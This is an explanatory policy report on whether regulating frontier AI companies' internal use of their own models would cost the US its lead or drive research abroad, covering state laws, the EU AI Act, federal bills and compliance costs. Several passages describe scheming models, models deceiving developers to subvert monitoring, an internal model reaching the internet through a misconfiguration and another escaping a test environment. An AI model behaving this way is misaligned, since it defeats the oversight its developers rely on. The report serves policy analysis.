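# Would regulating in-house use of frontier AI cost a country its lead or drive research abroad?

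## What is internal use of frontier AI, and what would oversight of it require?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train them. These frontier developers sell access to their models and also use them inside the company, often before release and sometimes with no release planned. This is internal use, which statutes and much of the literature call "internal deployment". Since 2025, legislators in the United States have begun to write rules for it. Opponents of such rules predict that oversight will slow domestic developers while foreign rivals, above all Chinese ones, continue at full speed (the competitive disadvantage objection). They also predict that it will push the regulated work into countries with looser rules (the offshoring objection). How plausible either prediction is depends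 heavily on the kind of oversight.

### What companies do with their own models

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, count a system as internally deployed once it performs tasks and produces value only for the company that built it. A prototype still in development does not qualify. In practice, it is hard to tell the two apart, which causes much of the legal trouble.

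Coding is the most familiar internal use of frontier AI. An employee gives a coding agent a task in plain words, and the agent reads the company's code, writes changes, runs them and corrects its own mistakes. Anthropic's staff use the company's agent, Claude Code, this way. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code.

In automated AI research, a model designs experiments, writes the code for them and analyzes the results, which speeds up work on the next model. Amodei has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set targets of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. If each model helps build a better one, which then does the same faster, progress could keep accelerating. This possibility, usually called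 recursive self-improvement, is behind much of the policy interest in internal use.

Companies also apply models to data that outsiders are not allowed to see. Elon Musk said in 2025 that Grok, his company's model, would read every post and watch every video on the social network X (more than 100 million a day) to match them with users. Kwon and Casper describe a hypothetical model with full access to behavioral records that looks for ways to keep people engaged.

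The model a developer uses in-house may differ from the one customers get. For research, developers keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Internal agents can also have permissions that no customer would get, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch a training run.

### Why some people want it overseen

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report from the safety group Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect the most advanced AI systems to exist first inside the companies that develop them. They are most concerned about two dangers. The first is that a company might unknowingly use a model that covertly pursues unintended goals, known as scheming, to do AI research, where it could gather resources and influence later systems. The second is that a company whose models rapidly improve one another might accumulate economic and political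 power before anyone outside noticed.

These were scenarios, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew little about actual practice. There is now some evidence for a narrower claim, that containment can fail. Lorica (2026) recounts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. The incident falls well short of showing that the model was scheming.

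Kwon and Casper make a more mundane argument, which holds even if both scenarios are unlikely. When a company releases a product, users complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Internal use gets none of this scrutiny, although decisions made there determine what the public will get later and how soon. Other dangerous fields work differently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they test on people.

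### Forms of oversight, from lightest to heaviest

Proposals for overseeing internal use vary enormously in weight. Sorted by how far they can hold up a developer's work, they run as follows:

1. Published safety policy. The developer writes down how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do on finding them, and must then keep to it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this form, despite the US federal government's opposition to state regulation of frontier AI.
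2. Confidential risk summaries. The developer periodically sends an agency an account of the risks it has found in its own use of its models.
3. Incident reports. The developer notifies an authority, within days or hours, when something has gone badly wrong.
4. Audits. An independent firm checks whether the developer has done what the rules and its own policy require.
5. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders work inside the company with continuing access to unreleased models. Anthropic already gives researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like an employee's, according to Lorica.
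6. Waiting periods. A new model may not help to build its successor until a set time has passed. Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for much stronger models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), while other proposals that Lorica reviews would require three to nine months of public release first.
7. Approval requirements. The developer may not take a given step until a public authority has permitted it. OpenAI itself once advocated licensing for powerful models, as CSIS recalls.

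Everything from published policies to embedded evaluators is light oversight, because the developer can keep working while it assesses, documents, reports or admits inspectors. Waiting periods and approval requirements stop the work. Both objections get stronger further down this list, and the biggest increase comes where the measures start to stop work, because a rival can use the lost time. The list ranks measures only by delay, so a company might well mind a resident evaluator more than a two-week wait.

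Several proposals would have developers evaluate a model before using it to develop its successor. If the company runs the tests and judges the results itself, it loses only the time the tests take, but if an agency must accept the results before work can proceed, the duty becomes an approval requirement. Lorica, who is wary of new regulation, finds the idea practical in principle but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. A bill that leaves those questions open could delay developers very little or a great deal.

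### What the American states require

California was the first to legislate, with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The act's heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) estimates that only a few companies currently meet both thresholds.

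The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish the required report on a new model only when it releases the model. Other provisions cover internal use. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

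The threshold for "catastrophic" is high. The term means a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

The incident rules are also narrow, because most of the definition of a "critical safety incident" requires actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that reached the internet through a badly configured network, without deceiving or harming anyone, would probably not count.

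Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, that cap is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

New York and Illinois borrowed this design and tightened parts of it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins.

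| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
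| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois audit is the most demanding duty in the table. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted material, lets the developer require them to read it on the premises, and bars either side from holding a financial interest in the other. Because the safety framework must cover internal use, an audit of compliance with it does too.

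New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is in effect a registration requirement, though it looks like an approval requirement on paper. The developer identifies itself and pays toward the cost of administration.

Support for this approach extends beyond safety advocates. In *Regulating the Frontier*, a report from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", arguing that detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology.

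### What the European Union requires

The case that the EU's AI Act covers internal use depends on several legal interpretations, some of which are still untested, according to Kwon and Casper. The Act applies when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". That seems to cover a company that runs its own system in the EU. However, the duties for general-purpose models refer only to placing on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most serious internal use involves such a system, because the developer has to connect the model to tools and infrastructure.

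The research exemptions are narrower than they sound. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think that using a model to speed up commercial model development would not qualify, because that research serves a product. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. On their reading, this exemption no longer applies once staff rely on the system for real work.

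Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way to meet the Act's duties. Signatories assess systemic risks throughout a model's life cycle and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But the detailed model report, which includes evaluation results, is due when the developer places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for purely internal models, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's procedures. This conclusion is in tension with their reading of Recital 97, under which many internal models would count as placed on the market and might therefore require the detailed report.

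### Three gaps

One of the three weaknesses Kwon and Casper find in these laws is ambiguous scope. Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, so a developer cannot be sure when experiments with a new model become regulated use, and a regulator cannot easily prove that they have.

Compliance also relies on assessments made at fixed times, while the systems keep changing. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model's abilities may differ substantially, but no update is due if the company's own criteria treat each change as minor. The next periodic summary will already be out of date when it arrives.

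Regulators know only what companies tell them, and they receive summaries without the underlying test data. New York's register lists developers but not the models they run internally. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and empowering public bodies to check their claims. Writing in January 2026, Kwon and Casper found no independent mechanism for checking those claims. Illinois has since adopted audits, which should narrow this gap once they begin. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and to respond to the challenge of recursive self-improvement.

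### What Congress is considering

Federal proposals range more widely than the state laws, and several focus on release. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only to models that leave the developer's custody, so it would not cover a model kept in-house.

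An internal failure helped win support for the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, co-sponsor Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The July version combined mandatory safety frameworks and independent third-party assurance with a clause overriding state safeguards, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

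By early December 2026, Congress was considering three main proposals, none of which had become law. The policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Such a rule lets the developer keep using the model internally while waiting for approval, and may give it a reason to keep its best models in-house.

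The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest in regulating internal use. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

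## What do the objectors claim, and what must be true for them to be right?

Opponents of AI regulation usually state their case in a sentence or two about China or about companies moving abroad. Each objection depends on several separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

### The two arguments

The competitive disadvantage objection has four premises:

1. Oversight slows the developer's work.
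2. Foreign rivals do not slow down.
3. The lost time changes who leads.
4. That change does more harm than the oversight prevents.

If all four premises hold, the country is better off without the oversight. Premise 3 could hold even if no rival takes first place, since a lead that shrinks from a year to a month could also matter. Premise 4 compares two kinds of harm, so measuring delay cannot settle it. Someone could accept the first three premises and still favor oversight because they think losing control of a model would be worse than coming second.

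The offshoring objection has three premises:

1. The regulated work is mobile.
2. Moving costs less than complying.
3. The rule stops applying once the work has moved.

If these premises hold, developers leave, and the country loses both the work and its ability to oversee it. A developer that moves needs new data centers, loses employees who refuse to go, and faces whatever rules the destination already has or later adopts. Premise 3 depends largely on how legislators draft the law. If the law applies only where researchers work, a company can escape it by moving them. If it covers everyone who sells in the country's market, the company would have to stop selling there.

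Opponents often argue both that regulation would cost a country its lead and that it would drive research abroad, but these objections partly weaken each other. A developer that can easily move to a country with looser rules does not lose much time, so foreign rivals gain little on it. A developer that cannot move faces the full delay, but its research stays in the country. The two harms combine only if moving is itself slow or if the research ends up in the rival country.

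### Why internal use is the harder case

Both objections are stronger for internal use than for products. Developers now use their existing models to do much of the research behind the next model, so a rule on internal use can delay that research, while a rule on release delays sales.

Suppose a product rule delays every release by two months. Customers are always two months behind, but research continues at full speed. Now suppose a rule on internal use slows research by 10%, an arbitrary figure. After one year the developer is 1.2 months behind where it would have been, after two years it is 2.4 months behind, and the gap keeps growing for as long as the rule applies.

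Recursive self-improvement makes a delay matter more because each month of lag means a larger gap in capability as progress accelerates. Acceleration doesn't necessarily increase the lag itself. In a simple model where the speed of research depends only on how good the current AI is, a developer working at 90% speed goes through the same stages more slowly, and its lag is 10% of the elapsed time whether or not progress is accelerating. The slowdown may also increase over time, because a burden on AI-run research has little effect while people do most of the work and a larger effect as models take over.

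Rules on in-house use are also harder to enforce against foreign rivals. A government can keep a foreign product out of its market if the maker breaks its rules, but it has no comparable power over how a Chinese company uses AI in its own offices.

Internal use also has no customers to tie it to a place. In 2024, OpenAI suggested that companies would leave California to avoid SB 1047, a proposed safety law for frontier models. According to Fortune (2024), the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, called this a "tired argument" because the bill would cover any company that offered services to Californians, wherever it was based. That is a good reply for products, but when nobody outside the company uses a model, legislators need some other link to the state, such as the developer's sales of its older models.

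Still, the case against regulating internal use has limits. The 10% example assumes a burden that grows with the research, which fits waiting periods much better than light oversight. The contrast with product rules is also weaker than it looks, because sales help pay for the compute that research needs. And if progress is fast enough to make losing a month very harmful, an undetected fault in an internal model is likely to be very harmful too, which makes premise 4 harder to defend.

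### What companies and officials have said

In its March 2025 response to a White House request for comments on a planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) counted among China's strategic advantages its "ability to benefit from regulatory arbitrage" created by American states. The term normally describes a company arranging its affairs to avoid strict rules, but OpenAI's example doesn't involve any company relocating. OpenAI argued that state laws would burden only American companies because they are harder to enforce against Chinese ones. This argument contains premises 1 and 2 of the competitive disadvantage objection.

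OpenAI added that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It proposed a voluntary partnership in which participating companies would share information with the federal government and get relief from state rules on frontier models. In the proposal, OpenAI mentions in-house work only in passing, when it asks for fewer barriers to companies' internal work on national security.

Google told the same consultation that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition in AI. It also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, according to Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. But Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, found that the biggest companies all had strong views on the plan and wanted different things from it. Anthropic warned in its submission, which Abiri quotes, that American developers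 might have to relocate overseas, but the reason it gave was a shortage of energy.

The offshoring objection appears in two other OpenAI documents. In one, a letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) predicted that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". None of these three outcomes means that development itself has moved, and an engineer who leaves California for Texas does not cost the United States its lead. In the same letter, OpenAI argued for federal rules over state ones and endorsed several AI bills then before Congress.

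OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) comes closer to claiming that development would relocate. It says companies decide where to train models based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", so complex and expensive requirements would give developers "incentives to train models elsewhere". But the consultation was about whether developers may train on copyrighted material, which can determine whether a training run is lawful at all. A duty to report on internal risks is a much smaller burden. OpenAI also had only a small research staff in Britain, so it was mostly describing investment that Britain might fail to attract.

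In the same document, OpenAI responded to the British government's question about whether to clarify the copyright status of models trained abroad. It said that copyright is territorial, and that restricting activities that are lawful in other countries would infringe on national sovereignty. A government that wanted to prevent offshoring would try to apply its rules to work done abroad, which is what OpenAI opposed. Whether Premise 3 holds therefore depends partly on policy that governments and companies argue over.

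The competitive disadvantage objection has come mostly from American officials. In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, wrote that President Biden's AI order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that it obviously would not. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Abiri quotes both. Sacks was writing about an order that President Trump had just rescinded, and Vance was talking about regulation in general.

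In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. Asked the next day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, and he suggested that winning would itself help with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). After a dinner with Amodei two weeks later, he still argued that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States (Kitson, 2026, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*).

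*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, told the two companies to go ahead and slow down if they wanted to. He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to an approval process that would supersede product liability. His invitation to slow down is hard to reconcile with his earlier position, because someone who believed that any American delay would hand China the lead would not invite the two leading developers to slow down, although he may have been taunting them.

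None of these statements is specifically about internal use. The companies were opposing state laws and copyright restrictions, and Trump was rejecting a general slowdown, which would include in-house work among much else. The speakers would presumably extend their arguments to internal use, and parts of those arguments would get stronger, as shown above. But the March 2025 submissions are not evidence that the companies had worked out what a risk summary or an embedded evaluator would cost.

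The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November gave opponents a more direct target. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this "speed limit" to itself.

### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, has examined the logic behind such statements in more detail than most people who make them. Abiri calls the underlying doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice," the view that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight. The doctrine makes sense only if three assumptions hold, which correspond closely to three of the four premises above.

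| Assumption | What must be true | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Durable lead | A burst of deregulated speed opens a lasting gap that rivals cannot quickly close | 3 |
| Low drag | Oversight costs enough time or money to matter in the race | 1 |
| Net strategic benefit | Being first adds more security than rapid, lightly governed deployment takes away | 4 |

The second label is confusing because the assumption it names is that oversight causes a lot of drag. Premise 2 has no counterpart in the table, but Abiri disputes it too, pointing out that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Those rules cover services offered to the public, so they are weak evidence about what Chinese companies may do in-house.

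Abiri disputes that a lead in AI lasts, citing benchmark gaps between American and Chinese models that had nearly closed by early 2025. The proposed explanations are cheaper computation, open publication, and researchers who take their knowledge with them when they change employers. If rivals catch up within months, a country that gives up oversight for speed gains very little.

OpenAI drew the opposite lesson from the same narrow gap, arguing that the United States could not risk any delay. If a few months' lead brings no lasting advantage, falling a few months behind does no lasting damage, and premise 3 fails. But if the timing is critical, even a short delay could matter a great deal. Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to expect timing to be critical, since a small lead at the right moment might then grow. Abiri's benchmark figures end in February 2025, so they cannot show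 whether leads still fade once AI does much of the research.

The evidence on how much regulation slows work comes mostly from other fields. A British program for testing new financial products under supervision cut the average time to authorization by 40% compared with the regulator's usual process. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. IBM more than halved the time it took to clear data for use after its governance program adopted shared standards for recording where data came from.

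These examples do not rule out that regulation slows companies or raises their costs. The British program was faster than a heavier process run by the same regulator, which is an argument for lighter rules. Drug reviews got quicker, but a company that needed no review would save the remaining 9.9 months too. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules cause harm, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The cases support the more modest conclusion that how a government regulates matters more than whether it does, and an opponent of AI approval requirements could agree with that.

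Abiri disputes the net strategic benefit, arguing that racing without rules reduces security over every time horizon: it spreads misinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, makes biological weapons easier to build in the medium term, and produces systems that nobody fully controls in the long term. The near- and medium-term harms come mainly from models that outsiders can use or steal. A rule on internal use might help with theft, but it would do little about what paying customers do with a model. The long-term danger is the most relevant here but has the least direct evidence, so disagreement over premise 4 is likely to persist whatever researchers learn about costs.

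Abiri's argument works best against people who think speed always beats caution, but few careful opponents of regulation need to believe that. Someone could hold that a 90-day wait would lose an important lead while a yearly audit would not. The three assumptions would then have to be tested again for each measure.

### Who benefits from the argument?

Each side accuses the other of protecting its own business. Critics of the objectors say these companies want to avoid oversight and are using China as an excuse. The large developers, in turn, are accused by their critics of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it to its own advantage, usually by burdening smaller competitors.

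The first charge has some merit. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI cited competition with China to support relief from state laws, favorable copyright rules, help with infrastructure and faster government adoption of AI, all of which would benefit OpenAI. Abiri goes further and argues that the doctrine survives because it serves companies that dislike accountability and politicians who like simple stories. But a convenient argument can still be correct. Developers know more than anyone else about what compliance would cost them, though they also have the most to gain from exaggerating it.

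Critics with different politics make the charge of regulatory capture, and Sacks's remark about a cartel is one version of it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights reduce their commercial advantage.

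Neither charge fits the companies' behavior very well. OpenAI once advocated licensing, then opposed SB 1047, then asked for a voluntary federal scheme, and in 2026 its chief executive endorsed a slowdown. Amodei has also changed his position. Abiri notes that in 2023 Amodei told the Senate that pausing American development would hand the technology's power to adversaries. OpenAI has even used the capture argument itself, warning in its British copyright submission that mandatory licensing would favor the largest technology companies over "medium-sized challenger companies like OpenAI". These shifts could reflect changing interests or honest changes of mind, and public statements alone are not enough to determine which.

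A developer would profit from a particular rule only if it hurt competitors more than it hurt the developer itself. The state laws now in force or about to take effect are poorly suited to that, because their heavier duties fall on the largest developers and spare start-ups. Limits on American companies' internal use also wouldn't protect them from Chinese competitors, who could continue using their own models internally. That protection would require an additional measure, such as restrictions on Chinese models.

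Approval requirements are more open to abuse. If a license costs every applicant roughly the same amount, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, while a smaller one may give up. An antitrust exemption that let the leading developers agree on a common pace could also protect them from competing with one another.

A waiting period could shrink the leader's advantage or preserve it, depending on which models it covered. If it applied only to a model well beyond anything competitors had, it would delay the leader and let the others catch up. If every American developer had to wait equally long before using each new model for research, their ranking would stay roughly the same, which would benefit whoever was ahead. Amodei proposed his wait for models much stronger than existing ones, so it would probably apply to Anthropic soon and repeatedly. That makes it an odd choice for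 a company trying to protect its position among American developers, though it does not rule out other commercial motives, such as building a reputation for safety before a share sale.

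## What does light oversight cost a frontier developer?

Published estimates of what a developer would spend on the testing, documentation and reporting that light oversight requires range from well under $1 million to about $25 million a year. That is usually less than 1% of research spending for the largest developers, which spend billions. The estimates are much weaker for researchers' time and for monitoring in-house AI agents. These matter more for the first premise of the competitive disadvantage objection, which is that oversight slows the work.

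### What a developer pays for

| Cost | What it covers | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Writing the safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports | Very little; mostly fixed |
| Legal work | Interpreting each law and deciding what to report or redact | The number of jurisdictions |
| Compute for tests | Running models through evaluations of dangerous capabilities | The number of models and versions tested |
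| Monitoring | Reviewing what in-house agents do, usually with a second AI system | The amount of work agents do |
| Researchers' time | Answering evaluators and auditors, waiting for test results | How often internal models and their uses change |
| Leak risk | Losses if secrets escape from an agency, auditor or evaluator | The number of outsiders who hold the material |

Salaries are a small part of the problem. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) used the highest salary it could find, €424,906 for a research scientist who tests models at Anthropic. Ten resident evaluators on that salary would cost about €4.2 million a year.

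Monitoring could easily become the largest cost. If in-house agents use a fifth of a developer's compute, and another model reviews everything they do using a twentieth as much compute as they do, monitoring takes 1% of all compute. Both fractions are arbitrary, but Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and 1% of that would be close to $400 million a year at the same rate. The law would account for only part of such a cost, because the state laws largely leave developers to decide how to manage the risks of internal use, and a company that lets agents edit its code has its own reasons to watch them.

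The risk of a leak is the hardest burden to estimate. If a Chinese developer obtained a training method from an agency's files, the American lead would shrink even though oversight had not delayed the American company. A 2024 federal proposal, discussed below, would have required developers to explain how they protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A government file with those answers from every leading American developer would be worth stealing. Legislators have tried to limit the danger. New York, for example, lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from their published reports if they justify the redactions and keep records, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

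Industry groups have complained mostly about staff time. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, wrote that an early version of New York's RAISE Act would "distract from existing risk identification and mitigation efforts", according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* makes a similar complaint about checklists. But if safety staff fill in the forms, they have less time for safety work, while research on more capable models continues at the same speed. That is a good reason to keep the forms short, but only weak support for the objection that oversight creates a competitive disadvantage.

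### Scott Alexander's estimate

The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, tried to work out how much of the American lead such rules would use up. Alexander favors AI safety regulation. He had in mind SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball, and he reasoned as follows:

1. The nonprofits METR and Apollo Research already run similar tests on public models. Alexander guesses that their yearly budgets are $5 million and $15 million, and rounds the total up to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries.
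2. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. Testing would therefore add 0.1% at most.
3. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay. They suggested a total of about 1% of training costs.
4. He expects safety advocates to ask next for third-party audits and for chips that reveal their location, which might add another 1%.
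5. The United States has about ten times as much compute as China. If training costs 2% more, the same money buys 1/1.02 as much of it, and the tenfold advantage becomes about 9.8-fold.

The arithmetic is right, but the training forecast looks far too high for a single run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the record cost of a training run over time. By July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. These estimates include only the share of the hardware's cost that the run used up. Testing that cost $25 million would equal 5% of the cost of a $500 million run.

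A single training run is a poor basis for comparison, though, because developers also spend heavily on experiments. OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models that year, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI. Testing at $25 million would have been 0.3% of OpenAI's figure and 0.6% of Anthropic's training spending. Alexander's forecast is closer to a leading developer's entire compute budget. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, though that presumably includes compute for serving customers.

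The correction matters more for the hidden costs. The 1% stands if Alexander's contacts were thinking of a percentage. But if they had a sum of money in mind, 1% of $25 billion is $250 million, which would have been 6% of what Anthropic spent on training in 2025. That share has probably fallen since, because spending has grown quickly. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the expense for the third quarter alone was higher.

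Informal conversations are also weak evidence for the most important number in the calculation. Alexander does not say how many people he asked or which duties their cost estimates covered, and employees who talk to a blogger about safety rules may not be typical.

His estimate also fits release better than internal use. Developers release a few models a year, but they may use many more versions in-house and keep changing them. If a law required full tests on four internal versions for every released one, the estimate would rise from $25 million to $125 million, or 3% of Anthropic's 2025 training spending. Existing state laws do not require such tests. But $25 million may be too high, because METR and Apollo do more with their budgets than test one company's models.

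### What if the burden is 10%?

Alexander accepts that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such burdens might add up, but his main reply is that chip export policy matters far more. He equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, we can convert added costs into days of lost lead.

| Added cost of training | Compute advantage left | Time lost |
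|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9-fold | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% | 9.8-fold | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1-fold | 15 to 30 days |
| 20% (two rounds at 10%) | 8.3-fold | 29 to 58 days |
| 100% (ten burdens at 10%) | 5-fold | 110 to 220 days |

A burden of 10% would therefore set a developer back two to four weeks, which is noticeable but small beside a lead of a year or more. Only a burden close to the one in the last row would use up a large part of the lead, and nothing in the state laws comes close to doubling the cost of training.

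Like Alexander's estimate, the table has the weakness of treating delay as money. A developer with 10% less compute stays two to four weeks behind where it would have been, and the gap does not grow as long as the burden stays at 10%. But a developer whose research runs 10% slower falls another 1.2 months behind every year. Which case fits better depends on what oversight uses up. Fees, salaries and test compute are money, but having a researcher spend every tenth day answering auditors, or leaving a model idle until its assessment is finished, is closer to a slowdown.

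For the richest developers, time is much scarcer than money. At Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, $25 million pays for less than six hours of compute. An assessment that costs almost nothing but delays an important internal model by a week could hurt a developer more than paying for the whole testing budget. Mandatory waits and approvals therefore burden developers far more than light oversight, which requires no such pause. A cautious company might still impose one on itself while its lawyers worked out whether a new use was "extensive" enough to count.

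In an earlier study of frontier models, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs. Duties that took up 2% of their time would therefore add roughly 0.6% to 1% to those costs, close to the figure Alexander's contacts gave him. The staff share may well be lower now that spending on compute has grown so much, but good researchers are still as hard to replace.

### What other estimates show

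The nearest thing to an official estimate of this cost for in-house work comes from the US Commerce Department. Under a rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024), developers would have reported every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions about security, ownership of the model weights and the results of safety tests. These duties would have applied whether or not the developer meant to release the model. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Even if one company did all 5,000 hours at $500 an hour, it would pay $2.5 million a year. The rule depended on President Biden's AI order, which has since been rescinded.

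*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) gives reasons to distrust that figure. It comes to 333 hours for each of 15 companies, and three trade groups told the department that it was much too low. An executive at a cryptocurrency payments company put the yearly cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Government estimates of paperwork are unreliable in general. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office found one that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

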